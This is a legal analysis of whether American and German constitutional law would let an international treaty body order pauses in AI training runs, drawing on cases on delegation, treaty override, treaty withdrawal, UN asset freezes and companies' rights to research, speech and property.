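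*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), which the Supreme Court cited in *Slaughter*, is the company's best precedent when one body makes a finding and others enforce it. Congress had told the Comptroller General, an official Congress could remove, to calculate how much the government had to cut from its budget. The President then had to order exactly those cuts. The Court held that the Comptroller General was executing the law, even though he did not make the cuts himself.

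The government would answer that *Bowsher* concerned Congress keeping control over someone who carried out its laws, whereas Congress could not remove anyone at the treaty body. The distinction is fair, but it is an odd defense of the President's authority because it relies on nobody in Washington controlling the body.

The government's better reply is that Article II concerns the executive power of the United States, while the technical body would act under powers that several countries had given it by treaty. Its finding would be an outside event that American law depends on, as in a conditional statute. The investigators and prosecutors would answer to the President, and they could decline to bring a case. *Slaughter* was a dispute over the chain of command within the American government, and a treaty body is outside that government.

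Supporters might also draw on *Cook* to argue that outside commissions are almost as old as independent banking, since the Jay Treaty dates from 1794 and the First Bank from 1791. But the justices compared the Federal Reserve with earlier banks that had also influenced monetary policy, and the Jay Treaty commissions did nothing comparable to regulating AI.

Whether people outside the government may hold the power probably depends on what the body decides. If it certifies a test result and the ban then ends for everyone, it has commanded nobody and does not seem to have executed a law against a private party. If it orders one laboratory to stop a run, it does much the same work as the FTC. Prosecutors could still decline to charge a laboratory that ignored the order, but few companies would risk a criminal case by counting on that.

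A defect of this kind would also harm a treaty more than it harmed the FTC. When Congress has unconstitutionally protected an official from dismissal, the Court has usually removed the protection and let the agency carry on. An American court could not give the President power to dismiss the Director-General, because the other states would have to agree, so it would have to deny the Director-General's orders any domestic effect.

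### Three ways to arrange a pause

Suppose the Director-General wants a company in Texas to pause a training run. Congress could make his order directly binding on the company. No American official would decide anything before the company had to stop, so Yoo's objection and the argument from *Slaughter* would both apply in full. Even if courts accepted that the Director-General is not a federal officer, they would still have to explain how he can command an American company without supervision by the federal government. An American court would probably refuse to enforce the order.

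Congress could instead require the Commerce Department to issue the order whenever the Director-General asks. The company would then receive orders only from officials appointed under Article II, which mostly solves the appointments problem but not the problem of control. The President could dismiss the Commerce Secretary, but the next one would have the same duty. Congress often gives officials duties they cannot refuse, but it normally sets the content of those duties itself. The trade panels support this arrangement and *Bowsher* counts against it, so the outcome is uncertain. Courts would be more likely to uphold it if the Director-General could only report that a training run had exceeded a limit already in the statute.

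The safest version follows the model of *FCC v. Consumers' Research* and leaves the Commerce Department free to refuse the Director-General's request. The people with power over the company would then answer to the President, which should satisfy both *Buckley* and *Slaughter*.

The drawback is that American compliance would depend heavily on who was President. Before June 2026, Congress might have reassured China by giving the decision to an independent commission whose members the President could not easily dismiss. Kavanaugh had already objected to leaving such decisions with independent agencies, and after *Slaughter* the members' protection from dismissal would probably be invalid. An AI commission has no eighteenth-century predecessor that would bring it within *Cook*.

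### A case that could settle it

A new challenge to the trade panels is the most likely way to get a ruling. An American industry that had lost money because of a panel's decision would have to bring it, and the governments would have to not settle first. If the Court held that an agency may not be bound by a panel with foreign members, Congress could hardly require the Commerce Department to obey an AI body. A ruling for the panels would help the AI treaty less than a ruling against them would hurt it, because the Court could rely on the panels' resemblance to courts and on their members' short, separate appointments.

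A chemical company could raise Yoo's objection more directly by refusing an international inspection and challenging the warrant. But a court could uphold the inspection because an American judge had approved it, without deciding what the inspectors could do without that approval. The courts would probably not decide whether a treaty body may give orders to private companies until a statute let one do so and a company disobeyed.

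## Whether a state can still override, leave or review the body's decisions

Defenders of delegation often answer constitutional objections by noting that the state can still resist the body's decisions. Its legislature can pass a contrary law, its government can leave the treaty, and its courts can refuse to enforce particular decisions. Critics doubt that powers so drastic or so rarely used amount to control. The other parties to an AI halt would worry that the state keeps too much control, because the more easily the United States can resume training, the less China can rely on its promise to stop.

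### How Congress can override the body

In the *Head Money Cases* (1884), shipping companies objected to a federal tax of fifty cents on each immigrant they landed, partly because it broke American treaties, they argued. The Supreme Court held that, as far as American courts are concerned, Congress may modify or repeal a treaty by passing a later statute. This later-in-time rule also lets Congress override a treaty body's decisions.

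Congress overrode a UN Security Council order in 1971. The Council had told UN members to stop importing goods from Southern Rhodesia, where a white minority government had declared independence from Britain, but Congress passed a law that let Rhodesian chrome in anyway. Congressman Charles Diggs sued to stop the imports. In *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the law openly violated the country's obligations under the UN Charter, but held that Congress had the power to pass it. The imports continued until Congress changed the law in 1977.

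A later Congress could likewise permit training runs up to 10^26 FLOP. American companies could then train lawfully under domestic law, but the United States would remain in breach of the treaty. Other states could treat the breach as grounds for ending the treaty and, under both AI drafts, might use force.

Congress would also have to say clearly that it meant to override the body's decision. In 1987 it banned the Palestine Liberation Organization from keeping offices in the United States "notwithstanding" any law to the contrary. A federal judge still refused to close the organisation's mission to the United Nations, because Congress had not plainly said that it meant to break the agreement on the UN's headquarters.

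If the council's decisions ranked with federal statutes, as Felizardo proposes, a later decision might override an earlier act of Congress. For example, if Congress permitted larger runs in 2030 and the council lowered the ceiling in 2031, a company could face an argument that the lower ceiling applies. If that argument succeeded, Congress would have to legislate again after every council vote. A court would probably avoid that result by reading the 2030 law as withdrawing the council's domestic power, but the point is untested.

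### The German ruling on statutes that break treaties

A German tax case produced much the same rule. A couple living in Germany had earned part of their 2004 income in Turkey, and a treaty exempted that part from German tax. A 2003 statute allowed the exemption only if they proved that Turkey had taxed the income or had chosen not to. They offered no proof, so the tax office taxed that income too. The Federal Finance Court thought the statute was unconstitutional because it broke the treaty.

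The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 15 December 2015* (2015) holds, by contrast, that treaties approved under Article 59(2) rank as ordinary statutes, so a later statute can displace them in German law. The judges reasoned that power in a democracy is temporary and that one parliament may not bind the next. They added that only the executive can denounce a treaty, so a Bundestag that could not override one would be bound by a rule it no longer wanted.

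Justice Doris König dissented, calling this approach outdated in a world that depends on so many treaties. She would have required parliament to weigh its reasons for breaking a treaty against the harm, and to first ask the government to end the obligation lawfully. In her view, Germany could have withdrawn from the Turkish treaty in time. Under her test, if a treaty allowed withdrawal on a year's notice, the Bundestag could permit AI training that breached it only if the government refused to give notice or a year was too long to wait.

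The majority's rule does not extend to transfers of sovereign powers, which the Federal Constitutional Court treated separately because parliament may give an organisation's law precedence over German statutes. If parliament had done that for an AI body, a statute permitting larger training runs might have no effect until parliament also repealed the body's precedence. The Court does not require a transfer to be irrevocable, so parliament should be able to repeal that precedence, but this would be a more serious step than passing a new tax rule.

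### Who may take the United States out of a treaty

The American Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but does not mention leaving one. In December 1978, President Jimmy Carter gave a year's notice to end the defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed the consent of the Senate or of both houses.

In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, but no majority agreed on why. Four justices thought the case raised a political question that courts should not answer. Justice Lewis Powell thought the suit was premature because Congress as a whole had not confronted the President. Justice William Brennan would have ruled for Carter. Press accounts such as Grist's *Trump just took his most dramatic step yet against global climate action* report that the Court called the issue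 a political question, but only four justices did.

Presidents have mostly acted alone since then. Taheran (2023), in *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination*, cites a count of at least twelve major agreements that Donald Trump left in his first term, five of them treaties to which the Senate had consented. Congress tried to resist in the defence law for 2020, which barred the use of funds to leave NATO. Trump signed the law but objected that it interfered with his exclusive powers. Another provision required the administration to warn Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over military sites. The administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department defended this as constitutional.

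The dispute returned on 7 January 2026, when Trump ordered agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies. The order's text in the Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), cites his authority under the Constitution and federal law in general terms. Of the 66 bodies, 31 belong to the United Nations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). IBFD's *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities* explains that leaving those 31 means ceasing to participate in or fund them.

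The list also includes the UN climate convention of 1992, to which the Senate consented by 92 votes to 0. Grist reported that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse called that withdrawal illegal. The environmental lawyer Michael Gerrard was more cautious, telling Gustin in *Legal scholars debate whether Trump can actually withdraw from climate treaties* that the Supreme Court has not decided whether a President, acting alone, may leave such a treaty, or whether the next one could rejoin without a new Senate vote. In November, EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reported that the exit was due to take effect in 2027.

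Under present practice, a President could probably withdraw the United States from an AI treaty without anyone else's approval. That helps those who want the body to remain under American control, but the President would hold that control, and the main objection to delegation is that it bypasses Congress. Withdrawal also would not end a statutory ban unless Congress had made the ban depend on membership.

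The Senate might try to prevent a sudden exit by consenting to the treaty only on the condition that a vote is held before any withdrawal. Taheran thinks Congress can limit the President's power this way and that the Supreme Court should hear a case if a President ignores the limit. No court has tested such a condition. She also notes that, under international law, the effect of a withdrawal notice depends on who sends it, regardless of the internal debate behind it. Under the AI drafts, a ruling against the President could therefore come after the country had given up its larger chip clusters.

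### Exit clauses in arms control

Arms-control treaties usually make leaving much easier. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and an explanation to the Security Council, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice. The United States gave six months' notice before it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019. After each withdrawal, it could build the weapons the treaty had forbidden.

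The draft AI agreements double the longest of these periods and take away the means of resuming training. Their drafters reasonably fear that a state might leave and then do what the agreement had prohibited. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. A state that could leave an AI halt with its data centres intact might start a forbidden training run within days.

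But a court assessing how much control the state has kept could give such an exit right little weight. Negotiators might instead require a departing state to leave its chips sealed and monitored during the notice period, then return them to their owners. The departing state would recover real freedom of action, and the other parties would have a year's warning. The other parties would lose some protection, however, because a year of diplomacy may fail.

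### Two challenges to Security Council asset freezes

Judges can sometimes protect a person from an international decision without withdrawing the country from the treaty. In the best-known example, *Kadi* (2008), a Security Council committee had listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and a European regulation then froze his assets. Nobody told him what the evidence was, and he had no court where he could contest it.

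The EU's Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi because it violated his rights to be heard, to judicial review and to property. The judges stressed that they were reviewing the European measure and had no authority over the Security Council's resolution. They left the freeze in place for three months so that the European institutions could correct the procedure. The Commission gave him a summary of reasons and listed him again, but he won a second time in 2013. The Court then required at least one sufficiently detailed reason for a listing, supported by evidence.

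The British *Ahmed* case (2010) concerned men whose assets the Treasury had frozen under the United Nations Act 1946. One order froze assets on reasonable suspicion alone, which went further than the Security Council required. Another applied the UN's own list and left the men on it without an effective remedy in court. The Supreme Court quashed the first order and the relevant part of the second, holding that the Act's general words did not let ministers override basic rights. About two weeks later, Parliament passed a temporary law that restored the freezes under the first order.

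Both courts blocked the domestic measure, but the international duty remained. *Kadi* also put pressure on the Security Council, which created an independent ombudsperson in December 2009 to examine requests for removal from the sanctions list. The Council removed Kadi from the list in 2012.

A general ceiling on AI training would differ from an asset freeze because it applies to everyone, and legislatures normally need not hear each company before making a general rule. An order to pause one company's run is much closer to an asset freeze. It singles out that company, usually on technical evidence, and may cost it a great deal before any appeal ends.

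### When German judges stand back

The German Constitutional Court has spent decades deciding how well an outside body must protect fundamental rights before German judges will decline to review its decisions. The dispute that raised the question began when a German trading company with a licence to export 20,000 tonnes of corn semolina exported only part of that amount and lost a deposit of about 17,000 marks. The European Court of Justice upheld the deposit rules, but a Frankfurt court thought they violated German fundamental rights.

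In its *Order of 29 May 1974* (1974), known as Solange I after the German for "as long as", Germany's Federal Constitutional Court claimed the power to decide whether German authorities could apply European Community rules. It would keep that power as long as the Community had no catalogue of rights that was adopted by a parliament and matched the German one. The court could not strike down a European regulation, but it could review how German officials enforced one, because they exercise German public power and are bound by German rights. The company in the case still lost because the court found no violation.

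Seven years later, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Eurocontrol I* (1981) dealt with Eurocontrol, an air traffic body that had no court of its own. Air tourism companies objected to its charges because they could contest them only in Belgium. The judges held that the Basic Law does not guarantee access to a German court to challenge an international organisation's own acts. They reasoned that other states might refuse to make treaties with Germany if it insisted on an exact copy of its own legal protection. But a transfer of power would be unlawful if the organisation's design undermined effective legal protection. The judges found this arrangement adequate because Belgian courts examined the charges thoroughly and Eurocontrol had to go to court to collect them.

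The last case in the line, Solange II, closely resembles a dispute over a prolonged halt. In 1976 a company applied to import 1,000 tonnes of preserved mushrooms from Taiwan. European rules restricted imports to protect the market, and German officials refused the licence. The company argued that mushrooms had since become scarce, so the restriction was no longer justified. The rules allowed such measures only for as long as was "strictly necessary". The European Court of Justice examined the Commission's assessment and upheld it.

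The importer then claimed that the restriction violated its freedom of occupation. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 22 October 1986* (1986), the Court refused to consider that claim because European judges had by then developed protection of rights essentially equivalent to Germany's. As long as that remained generally true, the Court would not review European rules against German rights. It has kept an exception for constitutional identity. In *Protection of fundamental rights in individual cases is ensured* (2016), it insisted on checking individual cases where someone might be punished without proper proof of guilt. A researcher facing prison under an AI treaty could rely on that exception.

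A new AI body could not expect the same trust at once. The German Constitutional Court took twelve years to move from Solange I to Solange II, and it relied on a long record of European judgments. A quicker route is for the treaty to send disputes to the courts of a member state, as Eurocontrol's did with Belgium. But the German judges emphasised that Belgium was a Western European state, and they might not accept Chinese courts so readily.

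### An American company's rights

In the United States, a treaty cannot remove constitutional rights. Clarice Covert killed her husband, an Air Force sergeant, at a base in England. An agreement with Britain let American military courts try such cases, and one of them convicted her without a jury. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled that the military could not try her. Justice Hugo Black wrote for four justices that no agreement with another country can free Congress or the President from the Constitution's limits. Two other justices agreed with the result on narrower grounds, but courts have since accepted Black's principle.

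The principle also protects speech. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the Court struck down a ban on signs critical of foreign governments near their embassies, although the government had cited its duty under international law to protect embassies' dignity.

An American developer might argue that a halt violates the First Amendment. Several appeals courts have treated computer code as speech, and a company could compare training a model to preparing a book. No appeals court seems to have accepted that comparison. Even if one did, a ceiling in FLOP applies regardless of what a model outputs, so the government would probably need to show only that the halt serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that could shut down TikTok in the United States, deferring heavily to the government on national security.

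Limits on publishing research are more vulnerable to constitutional challenge because they single out speech by its subject. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article about hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. It is therefore unclear whether an AI body could lawfully ban the publication of a training method.

The developer's property claim would depend on what happens to its chips. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that taking farmers' raisins required compensation, so collecting chips into government sites might too. A developer that keeps its chips and is still allowed to run older models has a weaker claim. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation, though the majority suggested that a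 temporary ban lasting more than a year might deserve special scepticism. If a council kept renewing a halt on training, the developer's case would strengthen over time, but winning would normally bring money rather than permission to train.

A company that faces a credible threat of prosecution can usually sue without first breaking the law. But if the treaty body's order has no domestic effect, a judge may find that it has not yet injured the company. Legislators find it even harder to sue. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed a suit by 32 members of the House against withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, partly because the members had suffered no personal injury.

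### A German company's rights

A laboratory in Munich would have an additional argument, because Article 5(3) of the Basic Law expressly protects research. The article doesn't give parliament a general power to restrict research, so the government would have to rely on another constitutional value, such as the protection of life. It would have a good precedent in a 2010 decision, in which the Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified organisms, including duties that affected researchers, and accepted that parliament may act before scientists have settled the long-term risks.

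The laboratory could also invoke freedom of occupation under Article 12 and property under Article 14. Germany's exit from nuclear power is the closest comparison. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, parliament set dates for closing every reactor, and the operators sued. In 2016 the Court largely upheld the closures but required some compensation for investments the companies had made after parliament extended the reactors' lives in 2010. The government agreed in 2021 to pay about €2.4 billion. An AI company that built a data centre after the council promised to lift the halt could make a similar claim, but one that built while the ban was already in force would have a weaker case.

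These rights are also untested against an AI halt. A company's route to court would depend on who made the decision. If parliament enacted the ceiling, German judges could review it fully. If an international body gave the order and had an adequate tribunal, they might decline to review it, as they did in the mushroom importer's case. The company would have to show that the measure affected it directly and would normally have to go through the ordinary courts first. A company based outside the EU may generally rely only on procedural rights in the Constitutional Court, so an American developer would do better to sue through a German subsidiary.

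### Reasons and an appeal

In Solange II, the Federal Constitutional Court said that an organisation with power over individuals must generally give them access to independent courts that can examine facts as well as law and remedy violations effectively. This standard also requires that people have a hearing, a chance to challenge the case against them and a lawyer of their choice.

For an order to pause a training run, this would mean telling the company what the body had found and letting it answer with its own evidence. The body could often hear the company before issuing the order, because a monitored data centre cannot be moved overnight, whereas money can disappear if its owner is warned that an account will be frozen. In an emergency, the body could stop the run at once and hold the hearing within days. The European judges in *Kadi* insisted on seeing secret evidence themselves, even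 where they might withhold it from the person concerned, which suggests a way to handle evidence that might reveal dangerous methods.

The tribunal would need the power to cancel the order. If it could only recommend a change, its existence alone would probably not satisfy the German test. It would also have to check from time to time whether an old reason still justified keeping the training run on hold, the issue the mushroom importer raised.

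Supporters of a strict halt may fear that judges would weaken it. A shared tribunal seems safer for them than national courts, because it would apply one standard to every company. If national courts decided instead, a judge in Karlsruhe might allow a training run that the same treaty forbade in California.

### Which disputes could bring an answer

The basic power to override a treaty by statute is settled in both countries, but the American dispute over withdrawal still needs to be tested in court. In January 2026 a lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity said the center was considering a challenge to the climate withdrawal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump withdraws US from 66 international organizations*. The center would first have to show an injury that a court could remedy. NATO might produce a clearer case, because a 2023 law forbids the President to leave the alliance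 without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an Act of Congress. A President who gave notice anyway would create the direct conflict that Powell found missing in 1979.

An American company probably could not bring the rights claims until the body had blocked one of its training runs. Germany's Constitutional Court could rule on the proposed appeal process before ratification, while negotiators could still change it.
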